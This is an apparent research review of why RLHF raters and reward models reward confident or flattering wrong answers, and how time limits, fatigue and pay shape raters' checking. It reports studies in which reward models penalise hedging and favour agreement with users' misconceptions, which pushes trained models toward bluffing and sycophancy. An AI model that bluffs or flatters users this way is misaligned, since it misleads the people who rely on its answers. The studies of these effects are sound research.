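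The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse answer had a high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores.

Raters probably did not teach the models this preference directly, since preference data rarely include confidence scores. The reward models may have learned a broader link between confidence and approval, then applied it to a format that raters had never judged. Checking the labels for errors would not reveal this problem.

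Leng and colleagues corrected the reward model by training it further to reward high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one, then used it to train a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B. On school mathematics problems, the gap between the trained model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 6.44 points smaller than after standard training, and it got 2.73 percentage points more answers right. The reward model therefore affected how honestly the trained model reported its confidence, although the experiment did not change the raters or their work.

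### Newer reward models still penalise doubt

The results above come from models and data that are several years old. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the OpenAssistant reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used and on four newer reward models, one of which led a public ranking of such models at the time.

A reward model that knows a subject should rank answers in this order:

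$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

Here $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one, and $U$ means the answer begins with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A correct answer without a hedge is best, but an incorrect answer is better with a hedge than without one.

All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge, which is the reverse of the correct ranking. Adding a hedge to the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

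The researchers could reduce this penalty without retraining the models. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, $h$, before turning it into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for hedged and direct versions of the same answers and used the difference to find a direction, $p$, that represents hedging. They then subtracted the part of each answer's representation that lay along this direction:

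$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much to remove, and a value of 1 removes all of it. After this correction, the reward models scored hedged answers higher than before, and their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. They still scored direct answers above hedged ones on questions where they could identify the correct answer, but on questions they got wrong, they now scored hedged answers higher. The models apparently contained some information about when doubt was appropriate, which the general penalty for hedging had hidden.

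Fein and colleagues tested finished reward models, so their results do not show how much of the penalty came from human labels. Evidence that people themselves penalise expressions of doubt still comes mainly from the older datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined.

### Flattering wrong answers

Raters may also reward a false answer because it agrees with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this in preference data from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then estimated which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the strongest predictors, but raters favoured truthful answers too. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%.

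The researchers then compared flattering answers directly with truthful ones. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. For each prompt, one answer agreed with the user and another corrected the mistake. To make the agreeing answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

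The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates how strongly the model favored flattery, because the agreeing answer was polished and the bare correction gave no explanation. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The reward model was trained on AI judgments as well as human ones, though the judgments about helpfulness came from people.

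Sharma and colleagues also showed the agreeing answers and the explained corrections to crowdworkers. Five people judged each pair without the internet or other fact-checking tools. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not written the prompts, so the agreeing answers did not flatter them. Those who chose a false answer may have found it convincing, so this result is relevant to bluffing as well as sycophancy.

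A larger test suggests that human raters have only a weak preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how strongly answers in three preference datasets agreed with users' claims. They calculated how often the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected one, then subtracted how often it agreed less, so a positive number means that raters tended to prefer agreement. The table gives the result for all claims and for three types of claim.

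| Claims by the user | Anthropic's data (HH-RLHF) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since a good answer should agree with a valid claim. But a reward model could still learn from these cases to reward agreement in general, even with users who are wrong.

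The datasets differ most on invalid moral or personal claims. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public, who usually judge answers to their own prompts. In Anthropic's data, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment asked people in five countries to compare answers for a study of diverse values. The strong preference in Chatbot Arena fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that bias is greatest when people rate answers to their own prompts. However, the datasets also differ in their topics and kinds of answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who the raters were or what they were asked to do.

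Reward models can have a much stronger preference for agreement. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The method that reduced the penalty for hedging did not work here, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones, among other drawbacks.

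### What instructions can change

None of these studies varied the raters' pay or time, so they show what raters reward under one set of conditions but not why. For example, Sharma and colleagues denied all their raters internet access, so their experiment cannot show how many more errors the raters would have caught with it. Instructions are a partial exception, because some of the studies let readers compare people or reward models that received different ones.

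Hosking and colleagues asked two groups of raters for overall scores and had one group check for specific errors first. That group's scores followed the reported errors more closely in almost every category. This suggests that a checklist can make raters give errors more weight, but the raters who used it supplied both the error reports and the scores, so a single good or bad impression could have influenced both. A checklist also can't make raters penalise an error they haven't noticed.

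Instructions can also change which answers a reward model prefers. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. The model then selected less sycophantic answers than it did without the request, but it still fell well short of an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

OpenAI uses instructions to discourage sycophancy. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September 2026, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies. It reports that internal documents show the contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as if it were human. It does not measure how this work has changed the model.

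Raters can often follow an instruction about flattery by reading the conversation. If ChatGPT praises a weak business plan, the excess may be obvious from the reply. But an invented citation can look exactly like a real one, so telling raters to reward accuracy helps only if they can check it and do so. Instructions can also overcorrect. OpenAI's request for "epistemic humility" seems to have made InstructGPT too cautious. Fein and colleagues found a similar problem in several newer reward models. Developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and some of these models now penalise long answers even when they are correct.

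*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a wider set of OpenAI projects that can involve more than ten thousand contractors. These contractors are not allowed to use AI for their work, and other contractors check their submissions for signs of it, such as repetitive wording or unusually fast completion. Several people have lost their jobs for breaking the rule. One said the work had brought no joy and that they had "just needed a little boost".

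Another contractor, who has trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices would mostly weaken the signal from other raters, but deliberately bad ones work against it. The contractor was unsure how much difference this made, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

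## Do time limits and fatigue make raters miss errors?

Raters who work on Google's Gemini chatbot have described working against a timer. Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters to Google, for the Guardian article *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, had dozens of tasks a day and ten minutes for each. Another rater started in early 2024 with 30 minutes per task, but six months later she had 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes longer. She began to doubt the quality of her work.

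Some of the pressure came from managers. When Rebecca Jackson-Artis joined GlobalLogic in late 2024, she heard that quality mattered more than speed and that her tasks had no time limit. Within days, team leaders asked why she had spent an hour on one task. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done" and not to worry about what she was "putting out there".

The workers Bansal quotes do not list the checks they skipped, and some checks may never have been required. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which summarises a 2023 Bloomberg investigation, reports that older guidelines for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, let raters judge an answer from what they already knew or from a quick web search, without rigorously checking its facts. A rater who never opened a cited source may therefore have been following the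 guidelines. In May 2023 a rater at Appen, another of Google's suppliers, wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic started with 25 "super raters" in May 2023, most of whom have advanced degrees, and was hiring up to 20 people a week by that summer. It had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May, after laying off hundreds. When managers told a remaining team that its workload would increase, a rater replied that it would be nice to have his laid-off colleagues back to help.

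Google told the Guardian that these ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment. If Google's description is complete, a hurried rater's mistakes could mislead the people who evaluate Gemini without entering a reward model. However, some of the work seems to have been used in training. Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25 super raters, told Fraizer that he rewrote AI answers and drafted detailed instructions that Google used to train its products. The interviews show that raters worked under tight limits, but not how many errors they missed as a result.

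### Experiments that impose a limit

No published study seems to have given some raters less time than others to compare language models' answers and then counted the errors each group missed. Wen and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes for some answers and ten for others, but the limit depended on the type of task. The closest experiments asked people to judge short news items.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 Americans to judge whether each of 32 headlines was accurate. Half the headlines were false. One group had no time limit. The other had six seconds per headline, slightly less than the 6.9 seconds people typically took in a pilot study without a limit. Everyone earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The group without a limit judged 72.7% of headlines correctly,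 and the hurried group judged 69.6% correctly.

The hurried group did not become more trusting. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, and time pressure reduced accuracy about equally for true and false ones. Even so, equal losses could encourage a model to bluff if most of its guesses are wrong. Suppose that 20% of guesses are right, and that hurried raters approve 3.1 percentage points more of the wrong guesses and 3.1 points fewer of the right ones. Approval of guesses then rises by

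$$0.8 \times 3.1 - 0.2 \times 3.1 \approx 1.9$$

percentage points. A model whose guesses were right half the time would gain nothing.

Time pressure had a more one-sided effect in Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips's (2026) *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*. For two weeks, 110 students received three news items a day on their phones, shortly after the BBC or the German news site Tagesschau had published them. Each item had a headline and at most three sentences. Students were randomly shown the original text, a paraphrase by GPT-4, or a version with false information inserted by GPT-4. Sometimes the text disappeared after seven seconds, though students could take as long as they liked to rate its accuracy. Other times it stayed on the screen beside the questions.

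Across 4,189 ratings, the time limit raised accuracy ratings of false items by 0.22 points on a five-point scale but had no significant effect on those of true items. The gap between the two narrowed by about a quarter. This is the more worrying pattern for bluffing, because only the false text gained approval. But the limit also stopped students from rereading the item while they answered, so some of the effect may come from having to rely on memory.

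An earlier experiment by Bago and colleagues, which Sultan and colleagues summarise, also found that extra time mainly helps people reject falsehoods. Participants first judged headlines within seven seconds while doing a second mental task, then reconsidered them with no time limit or second task. Their revised answers were more accurate, mostly because they believed fewer false headlines.

Two of the three experiments suggest that hurried people accept more falsehoods but not more truths, and the third suggests that they become less accurate overall. The effects are modest in all three, but the experiments only loosely resemble rating work. Nobody can look up a source in six or seven seconds, so they mostly measure the effect of thinking less. A rater whose time limit drops from 30 minutes to 15 may also have to skip checking outside sources.

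### When a limit does no harm

Time limits can leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. In *Crowdsourcing relevance assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and De Nart, 2016), online workers judged whether documents were relevant to a search query. Their answers matched those of professional assessors more closely with a time limit than without one, and most closely with 25 to 30 seconds per document. In *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), 60 people did a similar task with 15, 30 or 60 seconds per document, and even the shortest limit did not significantly reduce the quality of their judgments. But with so few participants, the study could have missed a small decline.

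A person can usually tell whether a document is about the right subject by skimming it, but checking whether its claims are true often requires information from outside the document. Findings on relevance judgments are therefore weak evidence about how well raters can determine whether a citation exists.

The effect of time limits on viewing pictures also depends on the task. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement between raters, warns that strict viewing limits reduce both performance and satisfaction. James cites Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, but their results were more mixed. They trained 30 people to recognise ten breeds of dog, then showed each person 250 photographs for a fixed time per photo. People who saw each photo for a tenth of a second identified 88.3% correctly, compared with 97.8% for those who had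 one second and 96.0% for those who had two and a half seconds. The researchers found no major sign of fatigue, and mood questionnaires suggested that participants preferred the shorter limits.

The shortest limit reduced accuracy most when people needed to see detail. When the dog was small in the frame, accuracy was 68.8% after a tenth of a second and 95.0% after a full second. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* describes a similar pattern in people judging whether two photographs show the same face. They did worst with a target of one second, which they struggled to meet, and better with two or four seconds. In both experiments, performance suffered when people had less time than the task required.

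Lim and colleagues could recover most of the lost accuracy by combining answers. When they sampled three people from the tenth-of-a-second group and kept only the photos on which enough of them agreed, the agreed answers were right 99.6% of the time, although only 161 of the 250 photos qualified. This worked because hurried people tended to make different mistakes. But three raters may all approve a convincing false citation if none of them has time to look it up.

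Raters who check AI output might also rely on the AI more when they are short of time, but the evidence for this is weak so far. In one set-up in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), time pressure only marginally increased people's tendency to rely on an AI's advice when they should not have.

### Time spent and errors caught

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to rating. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. One screen, for example, gave a company's 2020 emissions in one category as 533, "according to the AI", and asked whether this was correct, with the table from the report shown below. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves, so they knew where the errors were.

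People caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of errors where the AI took a figure from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. The rules were at the bottom of every screen and nobody had a time limit, so lack of time cannot explain why people missed so many of these errors.

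Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the remaining seven. People were still learning the task at the start, and everyone saw the same three tables first, so the drop in time may not reflect declining attention. It also cannot show whether people became less accurate, because Beck and colleagues left the first three tables out of their accuracy scores. They had deliberately made the suggestions in those tables either all right or all wrong.

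The simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero (below 0.04), and people spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. But when the researchers divided people into four groups by total time and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, slower people were more accurate. The slower people approved fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones.

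Even this adjusted result does not prove that a time limit would cause errors. Careful people may work more slowly and also catch more mistakes, in which case giving careless people more time might not help much. Difficult items create the opposite problem, because they slow people down and also lead to more errors. Lim and colleagues found this pattern in an older dataset, in which about 2,500 people labelled photographs without a time limit. Of these, 2,425 spent longer on average on the photos they got wrong, and only 118 spent longer on the ones they got right. Taking longer presumably did not cause the mistakes. Researchers can separate these explanations only by assigning time limits at random.

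Beck and colleagues randomly varied how much work it took to report an error. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other half and accepted more wrong ones, but overall accuracy barely changed because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A rater on a timer could be similarly tempted to approve an answer if criticising it means writing an explanation while approving it takes one click.

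### Tired raters and repeated labels

Raters may be able to meet a target in the morning but struggle to meet it by late afternoon. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes a data-labelling firm that timed a sample of work to set targets for its staff. This method assumed that any hour was typical of the hours after it, so the targets did not account for the strain that builds up as people work.

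For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five raters looked for unstated assumptions in political arguments. Most found more than two hours a day "excruciating", and they consistently reported that the quality of their work dropped after that point. All five were supposed to label the whole dataset, but only one did. The drop in quality is the raters' own impression, though, and the task was unusually demanding.

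*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) uses timestamped labels from three students, all native speakers of Setswana. Each student labelled the same 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear, in seven main batches between March and May. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

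The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was clear for only two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret it as a sign of "autopilot" labelling, in which a rater repeats a label without much thought.

With only three raters, one person's habits can change the result. Runs of this length are also not suspicious in themselves, since the average run would be about 1.6 labels even if the dataset's final mix of positive, negative and neutral labels came in random order. A batch with unusually many neutral tweets would produce longer runs even from an attentive rater. Runs of five or more identical labels are stronger evidence of inattention, and they also became more common in the later batches.

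Working faster does not seem to explain the decline in agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but most of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. Agreement fell most sharply later, after speed had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on.

Agreement was more closely related to when the students worked. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches overlapped with deadlines and exam preparation, which spread the work over more days, so the students' timetable may explain much of what looks like fatigue. The study had no independent record of the right labels, so it measures how often the students agreed, not how often they were wrong.

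*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports fatigue figures for people comparing language models' answers. Raters who chose the better of two answers took 45.2 seconds per pair, and the quality of their work fell by 0.08 an hour on the researchers' measure. Raters using the paper's own labelling method took 38.1 seconds per pair, and their quality fell by 0.03 an hour. Each method had only five raters, so differences between individuals could account for the gap. The researchers recorded how long raters took but did not vary it, so the study did not test the effect of a time limit.

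Most research on differences between raters is about lasting characteristics such as background. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that the same rater can also judge differently as working conditions change, and they proposed that stress might bias many raters in the same direction. Fatigue would be a simple example of a changing condition. If tired raters approved whatever reads smoothly, they would encourage models to bluff more than if they clicked at random.

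### Which errors a short timer should hide

A rater can spot some errors just by reading. Even a hurried rater has a fair chance of noticing that an answer gives two different dates for the same event. To find other errors, the rater has to open the cited source, run the code or redo the calculation. Raters with little time should be most likely to miss these errors, because they have to finish reading before deciding what to check.

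An invented example shows how quickly the time for checking can disappear. Suppose a task contains two answers of 500 words each, and the rater reads 250 words a minute. The answers make 20 factual claims between them. One is false, but it looks no more suspicious than the rest, and checking any claim takes two minutes. If the rater picks claims at random, the chance of catching the error is

$$d = \frac{T - R}{c\,m}$$

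where $T$ is the time limit, $R$ is the reading time (four minutes here), $c$ is the time per check and $m$ is the number of claims. The table uses the limits that GlobalLogic's raters described.

| Time limit | Time left after reading | Claims checked | Chance of catching the error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 minutes | 26 minutes | 13 | 65% |
| 15 minutes | 11 minutes | 5.5 | 28% |
| 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 | 15% |

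Cutting the time limit from 30 minutes to 15 more than halves the number of checks a rater can make, because reading still takes as long as before. The rater's detection rate falls from just above the 62.5% needed for honesty in the earlier example to far below it.

Real raters probably start with the claims that look doubtful rather than choosing at random. This would help them catch clumsy errors sooner, but it would help less with a bluff, since a confident tone makes false claims look less doubtful. Extra time also does little for raters who do not know how to check a claim, and in December 2024 Google told its contractors to stop skipping prompts on unfamiliar subjects.

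Automatic checks can catch some of the errors in code and mathematics that rushed or tired raters miss. Time limits and fatigue are likely to matter more when a person has to find and read a source, for example to check whether a medical study exists and supports the claim attached to it.

A developer who checks how often raters agree might still not notice the missed errors. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and could raise agreement "for the wrong reasons". At GlobalLogic, raters who disagreed sometimes held meetings to settle on a rating. One worker told Bansal that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer.

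## Does the way raters are paid change how carefully they judge?

A time limit puts more pressure on raters when it also limits their pay. A rater at Telus, a vendor that works for Google, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having five minutes to check YouTube videos that could last three hours. As this rater understood the system, someone who took ten minutes would be paid for only five. Another Telus rater earns $14 an hour. At that rate, someone who took ten minutes on each five-minute task would earn $7 an hour.

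This wage is nominally hourly but works like a piece rate, which is pay per finished task. Under a piece rate, each extra check lowers the rater's hourly earnings, whereas a rater paid for every minute worked loses no money by opening one more source. The pressure to skip checks can be even greater on Outlier, a platform for freelance raters, where some tasks expire after a maximum time and then pay nothing. A rater who has spent 55 minutes on a task with a one-hour limit could lose the whole payment by checking one more citation.

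Piece rates don't always lead to careless work. Al-Ubaydli and Andersen describe laboratory and field experiments in which a piece rate could raise both the quantity and the quality of work compared with a fixed wage. Workers did not know how well their employer could monitor them, and they took the piece rate as a sign that the employer could monitor efficiently. A rater who expects nobody to check has less reason to react this way.

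### Unpaid hours and unclear scores

TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Many also did unpaid work.

| Working condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---:|
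| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Receive pay when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Receive no pay for training | 26% |
| Receive no pay for tests to qualify for work | 53% |
| Have been suspended | 31% |
| Find the standards for staying in good standing completely clear | 14% |

Of those who had been suspended, 88% received no pay during the suspension. Unpaid training was more common among independent contractors, at 56%.

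Unpaid waiting can turn a modest wage into a poor one. Someone with the median wage and hours earns $435 a week. Three hours of unpaid waiting a week reduce their real rate to $13.59 an hour, and eight reduce it to $11.76. Some freelancers report earning much less. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a US worker at Outlier estimates earning less than $5 an hour, counting unpaid work.

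The survey cannot show how common these conditions are across the industry. The organisers tested it on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The union also had an interest in the results. The survey form, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, lists supporting organisations that build "worker power" among its goals. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) called the working conditions "precarious" when it announced the findings in a press release.

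The published results also contain small inconsistencies. For example, the share of independent contractors is 23% in one place and 19% in another. Some respondents moderated content or rated search results, so the figures do not describe only people who rate chatbots.

The interviews suggest how pay and job security could affect ratings, though the survey did not measure anyone's accuracy. One worker recalled the head of Google's rating projects telling a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". A former Outlier worker with expertise in business described being marked down by a reviewer who had none. This worker said managers sometimes avoided a proper appeal and advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks well.

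Among surveyed raters with short time targets, more than 60% skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because they had too little time, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping a task is better for the model's honesty than guessing, because it adds no false label. But a rater who skips a task halfway through may earn nothing for the time already spent.

### Higher pay often buys more work, not better work

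Most experiments on pay come from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for money. In the best-known early study, Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led people to complete more tasks but did not improve the quality of their work. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than those who earned less. Quality did depend on how pay was structured. Workers who had to finish a set of tasks to get paid did better work for less money than workers paid an equivalent rate for each task.

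Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) found that higher pay did not make workers more accurate, but telling them that their work would help others did.

Other researchers varied pay widely and still found little effect. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) summarises several such studies. In one, Buhrmester and colleagues offered 2, 10 or 50 cents for a five-minute task. In another, Andersen and Lau offered $2, $4, $6 or $8 and found no clear evidence that the amount affected how people behaved. These results may not apply to people who rate chatbots, because academic researchers often use MTurk for surveys and experiments, and answering questions about oneself takes less effort than checking a chatbot's claims.

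In a survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), workers said that, on average, they would not accept a task for less than $13.72 an hour, and they reported putting more effort into tasks with higher pay or a bonus. But one worker warned that extremely high pay makes people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them. This happens when a limited number of well-paid tasks go to whoever works fastest, and a developer could avoid it by giving each rater a fixed number of tasks.

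Changes in pay may affect how people work more than the level of pay does. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin and colleagues offered bonuses for good work on two similar tasks in a row. The size of the bonus alone affected neither effort nor quality. People worked harder and did better when the bonus rose for the second task, and they put in less effort and did worse when it fell. If raters react the same way, a vendor that cuts its rates partway through a project could get worse judgments than one that paid the lower rate from the start.

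### When a bonus improves the work

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tried to explain why such studies have reached different results. In their first experiment, they planted 20 spelling errors in an article of 500 to 700 words and asked 1,000 MTurk workers to find them. Everyone received 50 cents. Some could also earn a $1 bonus by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found, while others received the extra dollar regardless of how well they did.

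Both groups found 1.3 more errors on average than workers who received only the 50 cents. Higher pay therefore improved quality even without a condition, contrary to the earlier experiments. Many people did not earn the conditional bonus, so payments in that group averaged $0.97, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar.

The improvement is modest for a payment that could triple a worker's earnings. Finding 1.3 more of 20 errors raises the detection rate by 6.5 percentage points. In the earlier invented example, raters had to catch more than 62.5% of wrong answers for honesty to be the model's better strategy. A gain of this size would lift raters who already caught 58% above that threshold, but not raters who caught 30%.

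Ho and colleagues also told some workers that finding a single error would guarantee their 50 cents. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors than those without it. MTurk lets a buyer reject poor work and pay nothing, and a rejection also damages the worker's reputation. The workers without a guarantee apparently tried harder because they feared rejection.

To describe this behaviour, Ho and colleagues assume that a worker chooses the quality of work, $q$, that offers the best return:

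$$U(q) = p\,\Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

Here $p$ is the base payment, $b$ is the bonus and $c(q)$ is the worker's cost of producing work of quality $q$. The two probabilities are the worker's beliefs, which may not match how the buyer decides. A higher base payment encourages better work only if the worker thinks better work is more likely to be accepted. If acceptance seems certain, raising $p$ makes the job more attractive but gives the worker no reason to take more care.

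Unclear standards could weaken this incentive. A rater who doesn't know what leads to a suspension can't rely on accuracy to protect their income, and one who thinks it depends on speed has a reason to sacrifice accuracy. The threat of removal may therefore make some raters more careful and others more hurried, depending on what they think the vendor measures.

The size of the bonus mattered too. A bonus of 5 cents on top of the 50 cents did little, while each extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more errors found. Ho and colleagues use this to explain two earlier results. One experiment found little benefit from bonuses, but it offered only 3 cents on top of 30. Yin and colleagues found that bonus size made no difference, but even their smallest bonus was four times the base payment, and they had no group without a bonus.

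Workers who could earn a bonus only by finding every error that others had found did no better than workers offered no bonus, perhaps because some gave up. Requiring workers to find 25% or 75% of those errors seemed to help, although the evidence for 25% was weaker.

Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of task and found that a bonus for quality helped only on the two tasks where people who spent more time also did better.

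| Task | Did slower workers do better? | Did a bonus for quality help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | Yes, 0.42 more errors found per extra minute | Yes |
| Deciding whether two pictures are identical | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute | Yes |
| Copying out handwriting | No clear link | No clear effect |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No clear link | No clear effect |

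Workers copied the handwriting with 95.2% accuracy without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. They transcribed only 75.4% of the accented speech correctly, but a bonus still didn't help, presumably because they could not make out the remaining words however hard they tried. Ho and colleagues did not vary how long workers spent on the tasks, so the link between time and quality could partly reflect differences between workers.

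Much of the disagreement between the studies arises because money can't improve work that is already nearly perfect or that depends on a skill the worker lacks. Ho and colleagues add that some earlier experiments gave workers tutorials or extra instructions, from which they may have learned how much effort was enough. The workers in their own study had to guess, and they guessed higher when more money was at stake.

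Bonuses may help raters catch some errors in a chatbot's answers but not others. A rater who suspects that a cited study on naps does not exist can search for it, and a bonus might pay for a few more minutes of searching. That extra time may not help a rater who cannot tell a sound medical argument from a poor one. Some errors, such as the accounting errors that most people missed in Beck and colleagues' study, may need training more than money.

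### Paying for care that the buyer can't see

A company that buys preference labels faces a harder problem than Ho and colleagues, who had planted the errors themselves. It usually does not know which label is right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse this with the principal-agent model, an economic theory of how to pay someone whose effort the buyer cannot observe:

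1. The company offers a base payment and a bonus for passing a test.
2. The rater decides how much care to take, weighing the money against the effort.
3. The company checks the rater's answers to a few gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in with the ordinary ones.
4. It estimates from these answers how careful the rater was, and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

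Gold questions, which have known answers, are a noisy check on effort because careful raters sometimes make mistakes and careless ones sometimes guess correctly. Suppose a careful rater answers 95% of gold questions correctly and a rater who clicks at random answers 50% correctly. If the bonus requires two correct answers out of two, the careful rater earns it about 90% of the time and the random one 25% of the time. Working carefully therefore raises the chance of a bonus by about 65 percentage points. If a rater would need $7.50 to justify the extra effort, the bonus must be more than about $11.49 to make working carefully worthwhile.

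With ten gold questions and a pass mark of eight, the careful rater passes 98.9% of the time and the rater who answers at random passes 5.5% of the time. A bonus of $8.03 would now be enough. The company can spend more on checking and less on bonuses, or the reverse.

A bonus is also a weaker incentive if raters doubt they will receive it. In the MTurk survey, workers' main concern about bonuses was that the buyer might not pay them. A rater who thinks there is only a 50% chance of receiving a bonus they have earned would need one twice as large to make the same effort worthwhile.

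Real raters can also choose to be fairly careful, which makes extra gold questions less effective than they might seem. If a rater's level of care were fixed, the uncertainty about whether they would pass would shrink exponentially as the number of gold questions grew. But a rater who is almost certain to pass can save effort by taking slightly less care. Liu and colleagues show that, with $n$ gold questions and the best possible pass-or-fail bonus, the company's loss from being unable to see effort shrinks at the rate

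$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

When raters are paid for reaching a pass mark, going from 10 gold questions to 1,000 would cut this loss by a factor of about 17. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues find that pay which rises steadily with a rater's measured quality does better, since there is no pass mark for the rater to aim just above. The loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of gold questions, so the same increase would cut it by a factor of 100.

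The theory treats low effort mainly as random labelling, but a rater who always picks the more confident answer isn't labelling at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking raters for self-consistency, which doesn't require a known right answer, but this rater could be perfectly consistent. They would also pass every gold question in which the better answer was the more confident one.

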